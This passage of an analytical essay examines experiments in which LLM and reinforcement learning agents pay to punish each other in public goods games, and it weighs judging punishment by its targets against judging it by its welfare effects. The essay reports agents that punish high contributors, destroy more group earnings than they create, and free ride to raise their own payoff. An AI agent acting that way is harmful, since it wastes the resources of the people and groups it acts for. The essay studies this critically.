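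Before any punishment, agents earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Rewards move tokens between agents without changing the total, so any shortfall from this amount should be what punishment destroyed. The last column of this table gives that estimate. The other figures come from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and all amounts are in tokens per agent per round.

| Model | Contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Net earnings | Estimated loss to punishment |
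|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 98% | 48.07 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 100% | 46.83 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98% | 45.71 | 2.9 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.28 | 43% | 43.71 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 48% | 43.49 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.07 | 100% | 41.47 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 59% | 41.40 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28% | 39.83 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.57 | 70% | 36.95 | 10.6 |

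GPT-4o and o3-mini at its high setting contributed similar amounts, but their earnings differed by 11 tokens. The o3-mini agents created about 7.5 tokens each by contributing and destroyed 10.6 by punishing, roughly as much as the students in Athens destroyed. They earned less than they would have if they had all kept their tokens and punished no one. The model was expensive to use, so this result comes from a single run, and another run might have gone much better.

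Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most but earned less than GPT-4o, which hardly punished. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than any version of o3-mini but earned less than two of those versions. Contributions are therefore a poor guide to which of these models' groups earned more.

The estimates are rough. Llama gave only about 6 punishment tokens for every 100 reward tokens, so a loss of 4.4 tokens implies that its agents spent around 18 of their 20 extra tokens on rewards, which is only just possible. For o3-mini at its medium setting, the paper's cumulative earnings imply an average about 1.5 tokens higher than the average it reports. Using the higher average would reduce the estimated loss to 3.7 tokens.

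Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than the others. These models generally earned less too. When explaining their choices, o1-mini agents often wrote that free riding would maximise their own payoff.

The experiment had no condition without the option to punish, so it can't show how much the option raised contributions. For Llama, it may have raised them very little. In additional single runs, Llama agents contributed 94 percent of their tokens when a punishment token took only 1 from the target instead of 3, and 92 percent when punishing cost three times as much. If they would have contributed as much without punishment, then punishing only lowered the group's earnings.

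### Groups with and without the option to punish

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared groups that could punish with groups that could not. The study used twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each group, four agents running on the same model played ten rounds of the usual game, with the usual punishment effectiveness of 3.

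The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible. The largest drop was 53 percent of the endowment, or 10.6 tokens. Bin Tareaf mainly reports contributions, but a drop in contributions is enough to show that net earnings also fell in that round. Lower contributions reduce group earnings, and any punishment reduces them further. Before punishment costs, the largest drop would reduce each agent's earnings by 6.4 tokens.

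The agents also punished a lot, with median spending of 2.5 points per agent per round. If that figure is what punishers paid, punishment destroyed about 10 tokens per agent per round, while full cooperation creates only 12.

Many of these groups also had little to gain. Five of the eleven models with complete data contributed at least 89 percent of their tokens in the last round without punishment. For them, the option to punish could add at most 1.3 tokens per agent, and a third of a punishment point would cancel that gain. Among people, much of the benefit of punishment comes from preventing a decline in contributions, but only one of the eleven models showed such a decline.

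Models that spent more on punishment had larger drops in contributions (rank correlation −0.84). Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to groups of people. But falling contributions may partly cause the punishment, since they leave more low contributors to punish. Agents may also have punished contributors, which tends to make people contribute less too.

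Teo's working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), has evidence on whom agents punish. Teo copied the game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in sixteen cities, using 24 groups of four agents per condition. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

| Parameters, in billions | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting slope |
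|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Final contributions were lower with punishment than without it at all six sizes, so final-round earnings must have been lower too. The lower contributions reduced earnings by between 0.15 and 1.4 tokens per agent, and any punishment in that round reduced them further.

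At three model sizes, the targeting slope is clearly positive, meaning that agents punished high contributors more than low ones. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. Teo suggests that these agents single out the most conspicuous contributor from the start. That fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in round 1, even though it punished high contributors more over the whole game.

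The largest model punished low contributors more, yet its contributions did not rise. Teo does not state the unit of the slope, so it is unclear whether the punishment gave agents a reason to contribute. If the unit is punishment points, the slope of −0.25 is slightly steeper than the −0.2 needed to make contributing worthwhile, and each extra token contributed would have raised an agent's earnings by 0.15 tokens. If the unit is tokens lost, the slope needed is −0.6, and each extra token would have lowered earnings by 0.35. Points seem more likely, because the prompts asked agents to assign points. If so, the agents did not respond to a small incentive to contribute more. This fits Teo's other results, in which the models mostly held to one level of contribution and adjusted little to what happened during the game.

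These results also depend on how the prompt describes punishment. Most of the table's figures with punishment match those from a prompt that called it "deduction". When the prompt used the word "punishment", the largest model contributed 7.98 tokens, almost the same as without the option to punish. The model with 7 billion parameters contributed 16.03 tokens when the prompt used "fees", more than it did without punishment. The model with 14 billion parameters contributed between 5.92 and 10.70 tokens, depending on the word used.

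Teo tested four labels at four sizes, and contributions were lower with punishment than without it in 15 of the 16 combinations. The size of the drop varied. The amount of punishment is uncertain because the program recorded any reply it could not read as zero punishment.

### Rules that tell agents to punish

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether written rules help. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and the researchers normally multiplied contributions by 1.5 before dividing them equally among the agents. Each token an agent spent on punishment again took 3 tokens from its target. Every ten rounds, the poorest agent was eliminated.

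Some groups had no rules, while others could propose rules and vote on them every ten rounds. A third set received "evolved" rules, which another program had found by repeatedly rewriting rules and keeping those that scored well. The winning rules were for agents to contribute all 10 tokens, spend 1 token punishing someone who had contributed less in the previous round, and announce that they would contribute fully.

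The researchers then applied the same evolved rules at multipliers of 1 and 0.75. At a multiplier of 1, contributing only moves tokens between agents. At 0.75, it destroys a quarter of every token contributed, so the group earns the most if everyone keeps their tokens.

The evolved rules ranked first at a multiplier of 1.5 and last at 0.75, but their own score barely changed (0.470 and 0.477). This "stability score" combines productivity and survival, then subtracts a penalty for spending on punishment. Productivity compares the group's average wealth with what full contribution would have produced at the same multiplier. A group that contributes everything therefore gets the same productivity score whether contributing creates tokens or destroys them.

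We can still estimate net earnings from the productivity figures. Because some agents leave early, the average agent plays only 30 of the 40 rounds. The table therefore gives tokens per agent for each round played.

| Multiplier | Everyone free rides, no punishment | Everyone contributes, no punishment | Agents with no rules | Agents with voted rules | Agents with evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
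| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

The row for a multiplier of 1 shows that the paper's appendix is wrong to put spending on punishment at zero in every public goods run. Contributions can't change a group's total at this multiplier, so the agents without rules must have lost their missing 1.3 tokens in some other way, and punishment is the only obvious candidate. Their stability scores also include the deduction that this much punishment would cause. These agents apparently bought about 0.3 punishment points each per round.

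At a multiplier of 1.5, agents without rules could have gained 5 tokens each by cooperating, but they earned slightly less than if no one had contributed or punished. By the same method, they contributed only 1 or 2 tokens per round and lost a little over 1 to punishment. At a multiplier of 0.75, where contributing reduces group earnings, they contributed almost nothing but still lost about 1.6 tokens to punishment.

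The elimination rule may have encouraged punishment. An agent that makes a rival poorer is less likely to be the poorest itself, so punishing could benefit the punisher even if it never improved anyone's behaviour.

Agents with the evolved rules seem to have lost almost nothing to punishment. At a multiplier of 1.5, they earned 99 percent of what they would have earned under full cooperation. The threat of punishment may have been enough to sustain cooperation, as it was in the late rounds of the Nottingham game. But their prompt also included an instruction to contribute all 10 tokens, and the agents may have cooperated only because of that instruction. Repeating the experiment with only the punishment rule removed would show whether punishment mattered.

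The loss at 0.75 also came from contributions, not punishment. The agents earned 7.5 tokens, the amount everyone gets if all contribute 10 and nobody punishes.

In 30 runs across this game and two others, groups that voted on their own rules never adopted one that told agents to pay to punish each other. They favored penalties but expected someone else to impose them. A typical rule set a minimum contribution and called for automatic deduction of any shortfall, although the simulation made no such deductions. These groups still earned more than groups without rules at every multiplier. When contributions could not affect the total, they lost about 0.3 tokens to punishment, compared with 1.3 in groups without rules, so agreeing on rules may have helped partly by reducing punishment.

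In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) reached the more favourable conclusion that explicit punishment helped cooperative norms to emerge. Eight agents split restaurant bills, so an agent that ordered an expensive meal rather than a cheap one shifted part of its cost to the others. Prompts assigned each agent a strategy, such as always cooperating and punishing anyone who did not. Agents later compared their utilities, net of punishment costs, and tended to copy those who had done better.

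The choice of strategies made this result likely from the outset. Only the "reluctant cooperators" ever free rode, and they were instructed to cooperate indefinitely once anyone had punished them. A single punishment therefore secured permanent cooperation, a much better return than in any of the experiments with people. The simulation is a reasonable test of whether language models can follow such strategies, but it is weak evidence that punishment would raise net earnings among agents that are free to ignore it.

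### Learning when to stop punishing

Reinforcement learning agents start without a strategy and gradually learn to repeat whatever has earned them more reward. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) designed such agents to punish less when punishment isn't working. Their design addresses a main source of loss among people, who often keep paying to punish someone who won't change.

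Each agent first learns which actions by another agent reduce its own reward most, and treats these as defections. It then divides the game into periods and tracks how often the other agent defects in each. Punishment counts as ineffective in a period if defections are still occurring and have not fallen compared with the previous period, or remain close to their earlier average. The probability of punishing the next defection is

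1 − (number of periods in which punishment was ineffective ÷ number of periods judged).

If punishment has failed in six of ten periods, the agent punishes only 40 percent of further defections. Against an opponent that always defects, the probability of punishment falls towards zero. If defections have almost disappeared, the period counts as a success, so the agent keeps its threat of punishment. Agents also punish lesser defections less severely. In a version of the public goods game that allowed partial contributions, they punished these contributions at 70 or 79 percent of full strength.

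The researchers trained each agent on its net reward, which is what it earned minus what it lost by punishing others and by being punished. But they report group results as "collective environment reward", a gross figure that leaves out both losses. This figure can be high even when agents are destroying much of what they earn.

Their own public goods game shows how large the gap between gross and net reward can be. Five agents each decide whether to contribute 1 unit, and the game triples the contributions and divides them equally. Full cooperation produces a net gain of 10 units for the group. If one agent defects, the gain falls to 8. If the other four then all punish the defector at full strength, each act takes 0.7 units from the punisher and 0.7 from the target, so the four acts destroy 5.6 units. The gross reward is still 8, but the net reward is only 2.4.

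Tang and colleagues also tested their method in four small grid worlds, where agents collect coins, clear snow, hunt or gather berries, and it achieved high gross rewards in all of them. Once the agents learned to avoid defecting, there was little left to punish, so gross and net rewards were probably close by the end of training, though they would have been much further apart early on.

Whether those early losses matter depends on where the agents learn. In a simulation, the owner loses only computing time and can deploy the agents once the early losses have ended. Agents that learn after deployment would impose the losses on real users.

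The gross figures also don't show the benefit of adapting punishment to the opponent. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adjustable probability with a constant 1, collective reward fell by less than 0.2 percent in every grid world. Agents trained together soon stopped defecting in both versions, so there was little wasted punishment to avoid. Against an opponent programmed always to defect, the adaptive version cut back its punishment, while the constant version kept punishing. Comparing net rewards against such opponents would show how much more reward an agent keeps by adapting.

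One of the rival methods gave agents an artificial bonus for punishing in line with the group's consensus. In the coin game, these agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Alam and Rai's human punishers also received a bonus, but they were far more selective.

### Small models and short prompts

All of the language-model results come from small or older models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2025, on models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Bin Tareaf's models had to fit on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf warns that the study does not establish how the most capable models behave. Teo's largest model had 32 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues' agents are much simpler systems that can only play the game they were trained on.

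The prompts were also short, typically a page or less of rules and some recent results, followed by a request for a number. In most of the experiments, agents could not discuss what had gone wrong, explain a low contribution or warn a free rider, as agents in a real team could. Small changes in the prompt can also have large effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, one model in Bin Tareaf's study cooperated 58 percentage points less often when the prompt listed the two actions in the opposite order.

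More capable models might well respond to punishment differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which larger models defected in the last round of games with a known end, which Teo's own models did not do. In one of Bin Tareaf's bargaining games, only one of twelve models adjusted its decisions correctly when the payoffs changed, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Agents that follow their incentives this closely would probably free ride more when nobody can punish them, which would give punishment more room to raise group earnings. They would also be more likely to start contributing once punishment made free riding unprofitable.

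That would help only if the punishment fell mainly on low contributors, as it did at just one of Teo's six model sizes.

Nearly all of these groups also consisted of copies of a single model. Agents from different developers may have different ideas of what a fair contribution is, much like the players in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups.

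## Should an AI agent's punishment be judged by its effects or by its targets?

A developer who lets an AI agent punish others needs a way to tell whether it punishes well. An agent punishes well under the target criterion if it punishes those who broke the cooperative norm, and under the welfare criterion if its punishment raises the group's total net earnings. An agent can meet one criterion but not the other. Teo's 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more than high ones, but its groups contributed slightly less than groups that could not punish.

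To apply the target criterion, an evaluator chooses a norm, such as "give at least as much as the punisher gave", and calculates what share of the agent's points went to players who fell short of it. To apply the welfare criterion, the evaluator has to estimate what the group would have earned if the agent had behaved the same way but never punished. For the usual four-player game, the accounting rule gives

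welfare effect per round = 0.6 × extra tokens contributed − 4 × extra points given.

Both terms cover the whole group, so they include any points that other players give in revenge.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar distinction for cooperation in general. It defines an agent's cooperativeness by the weight the agent gives to another agent's welfare, but mentions the other agent's expected reward as an alternative measure. The two can differ, because an agent can give its partners' welfare full weight and still fail to benefit them.

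### Two invented agents

Suppose agent A gives punishment points only to free riders, at 2 points a round. Agent B gives half a point a round on average, and a fifth of its points go to players who contributed everything.

| | Points given per round | Share of points on free riders | Change in the group's contributions | Welfare effect per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with partners who ignore punishment | 2 | 100% | 0 | −8 |
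| A, with partners who respond | 2 | 100% | +20 | +4 |
| B | 0.5 | 80% | +6 | +1.6 |

A never punishes cooperators, while B sometimes does. If nobody responds to A's punishment, it destroys 8 tokens a round, and B leaves its group richer. If A's partners respond with 20 extra tokens, A ranks above B on group earnings. A behaves identically in both cases, so its rank depends on its partners.

### Why good aim is not enough

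An agent can punish the right players far too heavily, and judging punishment by its targets doesn't detect this. In the public goods game that Tang and colleagues used to train their agents, a free rider saves 0.4 units. By their derivation, a fine of just over 0.1 from each of the four other agents makes contributing more profitable. In training, the agents learned to cooperate fully whenever the fine was at least 0.3, whatever the cost to the punisher. The main experiments nevertheless used a fine and cost of 0.7, so four agents punishing one defector destroy 5.6 units, compared with 2.4 if both were 0.3.

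The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham described four kinds of case in which nobody should punish. His chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* (Econlib) starts from the premise that "all punishment in itself is evil" and so is justified only if it prevents a greater evil. Each of his cases has a counterpart in these games.

Punishment is *groundless* if the punished act did no harm on the whole. The evolved rule of Niranjani and colleagues called for agents to punish low contributors even at a multiplier of 0.75, where each contribution made the group poorer. An agent that followed the rule would have punished exactly the players the norm targeted, but for doing what was best for the group.

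Punishment is *inefficacious* if it can't change what people do. Bentham's examples include laws passed after the act, laws that nobody announced, and offenders too young, insane or drunk for the threat to influence them. Punishing a language model that contributes the same amount whatever happens to it is also inefficacious, as is punishing an agent that never learns it was punished. The contribution prompts that Teo prints list earlier contributions and earnings but don't mention punishment. If the agents in the punishment condition saw the same text, a punished agent could at most have noticed that it had earned less, so its weak response would not be surprising.

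Punishment is *unprofitable* if it does more harm than it prevents, as when a punishment point raises contributions by fewer than 6.7 tokens in the usual game. Bentham thought that one could find such cases only by examining each offence separately. That approach suits this field, because punishment at the same prices has produced both gains and losses.

Finally, punishment is *needless* if something less burdensome, such as Bentham's example of instruction, would work as well. Instruction is unusually easy for developers, who can often write "contribute all your tokens" into an agent's prompt. Any benefit from punishment should then be measured against what that sentence achieves alone.

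Han and colleagues reach a similar position from their evolutionary models, where stronger punishment usually lowered welfare even though cooperators were never punished. They argue that people who design incentives should aim mainly for welfare, net of all costs, rather than the most cooperation possible. They are discussing whole systems of incentives, but the reasoning also applies to a single agent. If cooperation is valuable because of what it produces, an agent defeats the purpose of enforcing it if the enforcement costs more than the cooperation produces.

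They add that welfare is especially convenient when people disagree about which norm to promote, and give school curricula and environmental policy as examples. I find this less convincing. Everyone can count tokens in a public goods game, but people who disagree about whether schools should favour science or the arts will probably also disagree about how to measure the welfare each produces. Using welfare may then just replace one dispute with another.

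### Why aim still matters

An agent's targets are much easier to observe than the effects of its punishment. In Teo's punishment prompt, an agent reads that it contributed 10 tokens and that the others contributed 14, 8 and 11, and then assigns points. A single answer shows whether it punished the player who gave 8 or the one who gave 14. The evaluator can invent the other players and repeat the question with hundreds of different contributions.

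Earnings are noisier, and with ten groups per condition, even the Melbourne gain of 2.5 tokens per person per round could have been chance. By a rough calculation, an experimenter would need about 40 groups per condition to detect a gain of that size reliably. Taking punishment away from one agent in a group of four may well have a smaller effect, and detecting one a quarter as large would take about 600 groups per condition.

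Welfare scores may also go out of date when an agent's partners change. Teo's models hardly adjusted to what happened during a game. The newer models in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) consistently defected in single-round dilemmas and mostly explained their decisions by their own payoffs and the game's equilibrium. Such models should respond more than Teo's to a fine that makes defection unprofitable. An agent like A could therefore lose tokens among older models and gain them among newer ones, while a record of whom it punishes would still be accurate.

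*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) sets a precedent for scoring behaviour instead of welfare. Its score is the proportion of agents in the group that play cooperative strategies, chosen partly to avoid comparing one agent's welfare with another's, a well-known problem in philosophy and economics. But this score also depends on the partners, and it doesn't subtract the cost of enforcement, so an agent that achieved full cooperation by fining everyone heavily would score as well as one that achieved it by asking.

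In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli proposes that some studies measure how strongly an agent has a given property and others find out how that property affects outcomes. Her list of properties includes how actively an agent sanctions others to uphold established norms. She doesn't claim that any listed property is desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. Under her proposal, testing whether an agent punishes the right targets would measure a property of the agent, and a separate study would still have to show that punishing the right targets leads to good results.

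The target criterion also requires some judgement. If a target gave more than the punisher but less than the group average, whether the punishment was well aimed depends on which norm the evaluator chooses. Tang and colleagues' agents use another standard, harm to their own reward, which need not mean harm to the group.

An agent's choice of targets is not completely fixed either. Teo's 7-billion-parameter model punished high contributors more over the whole game, but an evaluator who tested only its opening moves would have classed it as a punisher of free riders. Tilli likewise warns that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another.

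### How to test the effect on welfare

The obvious test is to replace the agent with a copy that contributes in the same way but never punishes, rerun the game with the same partners, and compare total net earnings. Researchers who train groups of agents already use a similar method, called difference rewards. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes subtracting from the group's actual reward the reward it would have received if the agent had taken some default action and the others had acted the same.

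If the evaluator held the other players' actions fixed, it would wrongly score each punishment point at −4, because the only possible benefit of punishment is that other players contribute more later. The evaluator therefore has to replay the whole game and let the other players react.

Asking a language model to predict the result of a replay costs less than running one, but the prediction can be wrong. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with teams of agents that worked together on planning tasks in a version of Minecraft. The model incorrectly predicted what would happen without a given agent in 30 to 52 percent of cases, usually because it expected the team to succeed when the team failed. A more capable model was not consistently better. These were not punishment games, but predicting how partners would react to a missing threat doesn't seem any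 easier.

Making the copy by removing the punishment stage from a language model's prompt could change how much it contributes, since Teo's agents contributed several tokens more or less depending on a single word. The evaluator could instead leave the prompt alone and cancel the agent's punishment points before they take effect, but then the agent may react to its punishments having no effect. If both versions give similar results, the choice between them probably doesn't matter.

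Comparing an agent with a copy that never punishes shows whether its punishment helps, but not whether its choice of targets helps. Zhang and Chang (2026) describe the same problem for other parts of AI agents in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*. In one case, an agent completed more tasks when a monitor warned it about faults and gave it information for recovering from them. Giving the same number of warnings at other moments did not detectably change this gain, so the benefit evidently came from the information and not from the timing. They recommend comparing a decision rule with another rule that acts equally often.

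For punishment, that means adding a copy that gives as many points as the agent but picks its targets at random. A second copy that leaves out only the points the agent gives to contributors would also be a useful comparison. The results for agent B might look like this, using invented numbers.

| Version of agent B | Points per round | Change in the group's contributions | Welfare effect per round |
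|---|---|---|---|
| Never punishes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishes random players | 0.5 | +1 | −1.4 |
| Original | 0.5 | +6 | +1.6 |
| Punishes only free riders | 0.4 | +7 | +2.6 |

B's choice of targets is worth 3 tokens a round compared with choosing at random. But its punishment of contributors still costs the group 1 token a round, which the score of +1.6 does not show. An evaluator can use these comparisons to measure, in tokens, how much choosing targets well matters in a particular group.

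The agent's partners should vary too. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) argues that social intelligence is relative, so a test has to specify the other agents. Tewolde and colleagues had every combination of six models play together and found that the cooperation sustained by repeated play deteriorated drastically when partners varied. Smith and colleagues place the agent under test in the majority in some groups and in the minority in others. None of these studies was designed to test costly punishment, but an evaluator could borrow their methods.

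Some partners should be exploiters that free ride until someone stops them, because an evaluator who tested an agent only with friendly partners would see the costs of punishment and little of what it prevents. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark adapted from the board game Diplomacy, measures both the welfare models obtain and how exploitable they are. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, also asks evaluators to take exploitability into account. It uses punitiveness as its example of a tendency that can support cooperation in one context and conflict in another.

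The final sum should count all sanction costs, including any change in what the other agents spend on punishing. If agent A's punishing lets two partners stop punishing, the amount they save counts in favour of A's punishing.

### Threats that nobody carries out

An agent that deters everyone from free riding never has to punish, so the target criterion has no punishment points to assess. An evaluator can still show the agent an invented free rider and see what it does. The replacement test can detect the agent's threat of punishment if its partners notice that the threat is gone. If they can't tell, they will keep contributing until one of them happens to free ride, so the test needs enough rounds and at least one partner who will try free riding.

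Judging punishment by its effects is also difficult when several agents make the same threat, because the result depends on how many of them there are. Suppose up to three agents in the usual game always contribute and would each spend 3 points on punishing a free rider. The fourth agent free rides unless punishment would take more than the 12 tokens it gains. One punisher takes only 9 tokens, so the fourth agent keeps free riding and the punisher keeps paying. Two punishers would take 18, so it contributes and nobody has to punish.

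| Number of agents willing to punish | What the fourth agent does | Group earnings compared with no punishers | Effect of the last punisher added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free rides | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | Contributes | +12 | +24 |
| 3 | Contributes | +12 | 0 |

In a group with three punishers, replacing any one of them changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though together they add 12 tokens a round. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could have joined. It gives each punisher (−12 + 24 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4 tokens.

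Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time identified a team's most important members about as well as methods that test many combinations, with much less computation. But this method can miss the effect of a threat when several agents make it, because the others still make the threat after one is removed. The Shapley value can also mislead, because its average of 4 tokens hides how much damage a lone punisher does. A developer who knows how many punishers a group will contain should use the figure for that number instead of the average.

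### Punishing an innocent player

Someone who cares only about total earnings would have to approve of punishing a contributor if this frightened enough free riders into contributing. That could happen only if other players saw the punishment. They don't see it in the standard design, but agents in a real system might.

In the usual four-player game, a punishment point raises the group's total earnings but leaves the victim with fewer tokens only if it brings in between 6.7 and 7.5 extra tokens. Below 6.7 the group doesn't gain, and at 7.5 the victim's share of the extra tokens makes up for the 3 it lost. The range is much wider in large groups. With 20 players and an MPCR of 0.1, a point that brings in 10 extra tokens raises total earnings by 6 but leaves the victim 2 tokens poorer.

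A defender of the welfare criterion can reply that punishing an agent for something it did not do rarely works for long, because it weakens the reason to contribute, and the data from the sixteen cities support this. The defender can add that punishing a free rider is usually the relevant alternative and would do more good. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the facts of the case. Bentham's rule against groundless punishment doesn't settle the matter either. He derives the rule from total happiness, so it is hard to see why he should keep to it when breaking it would raise the total. If it is wrong even then to fine the agent's owner, the reason must be something other than the effect on total happiness.

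### Who chooses the horizon?

Suppose A's partners ignore its punishment for five rounds. Then one free rider starts contributing 20 tokens, and A has nobody left to punish. The group loses 40 tokens in the first five rounds and then gains 12 a round, so it is 4 tokens behind after eight rounds and 8 ahead after nine. An evaluator could therefore get a result for or against A by choosing how many rounds to count.

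This is a good reason to fix the horizon before running the test and to publish the running total for every round. It is a weaker reason to abandon the welfare criterion, because developers often know roughly how long their agents will work together. An evaluator who prefers the target criterion has similar freedom in choosing the norm, and should also choose it in advance.

### Who bears the loss?

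Total earnings don't show who bears the cost. Suppose the version of A that raises earnings by 4 tokens a round has one partner who starts contributing 20 tokens and another who keeps free riding and receives A's 2 points.

| | From the extra contributions | From punishment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | +8 | −2 | +6 |
| Partner who starts contributing | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Partner who keeps free riding | +8 | −6 | +2 |
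| Third partner | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| The group | +12 | −8 | +4 |

Only the partner who gave in loses, while the one that A punishes gains slightly. Bentham counted this kind of loss among the harms of punishment. He distinguished the restraint felt by people who obey a law from the fear and suffering of those who break it, and from the distress of people connected with them. The accounting rule includes the loss from obeying, but not fear or sympathetic distress.

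*Counterfactual harm* (2022) provides a way to report such losses separately from gains. It compares an AI system's action with a default action and measures both benefit and harm. Benefit minus harm equals the overall change in expected utility. The definition concerns a single user, but we can apply it to each player in turn. If the default is never to punish, A produces 16 tokens of benefit and 12 of harm. Someone who gives harm twice the weight of benefit would score A at −8 instead of +4.

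Many people would not count this harm against A, since the partner who gave in lost only its gains from free riding. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer distribution may be preferable even if the total is lower. Their proposed objective leaves out fairness, so anyone who cares about it has to add it.

### Using both

Reporting aim and welfare side by side would be more informative than reporting either alone, but it would not settle a choice between A with unresponsive partners and B. Combining them into a single score would settle it, but the evaluator would first have to assign a value in tokens to each point that hits a contributor. The experiments don't establish what that value should be.

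The developer could also combine the two tests by ruling out agents that knowingly punish contributors, then picking whichever of the rest leaves the group richest. This would exclude the original B but allow the version that punishes only free riders, which would earn the group 1 token a round more. Among partners who ignore punishment, an agent that never punishes would earn the group 8 tokens a round more than A.

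This seems to me the best option, though the limit would cost the group 1.6 tokens a round if the only choices were the original B and an agent that never punishes. People who care only about total earnings have no reason to accept that loss, except perhaps as protection against a welfare test that used the wrong partners. People who think contributors have a right not to be punished will accept it, and more experiments can't resolve that disagreement.

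The word "knowingly" matters because records contain errors. An agent in the Sydney game would have had to stop punishing altogether to avoid ever punishing a contributor by mistake. A developer could instead allow punishment only when the target has probably free ridden. In that game, the agent could then act on a record that shows a player didn't contribute if half the players contribute, but should ignore it if everyone does.

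The limit on punishment also has to be tied to a norm worth enforcing. In a public goods game, an agent has to check that contributions increase the group's total before it treats low contributors as offenders. The agents with evolved rules in Niranjani and colleagues' study had no instruction to check this.

Forbidding punishment entirely would be simpler, and right wherever no punishing agent beats a non-punishing one. But it could remove an effective threat. In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, penalising the punishers drove cooperation nearly to zero, below its level with no institution. Those punishers punished only defectors, so the result is a reason not to ban well-aimed punishment. It doesn't apply to agents like Teo's mid-sized models, which punished the highest contributors most.
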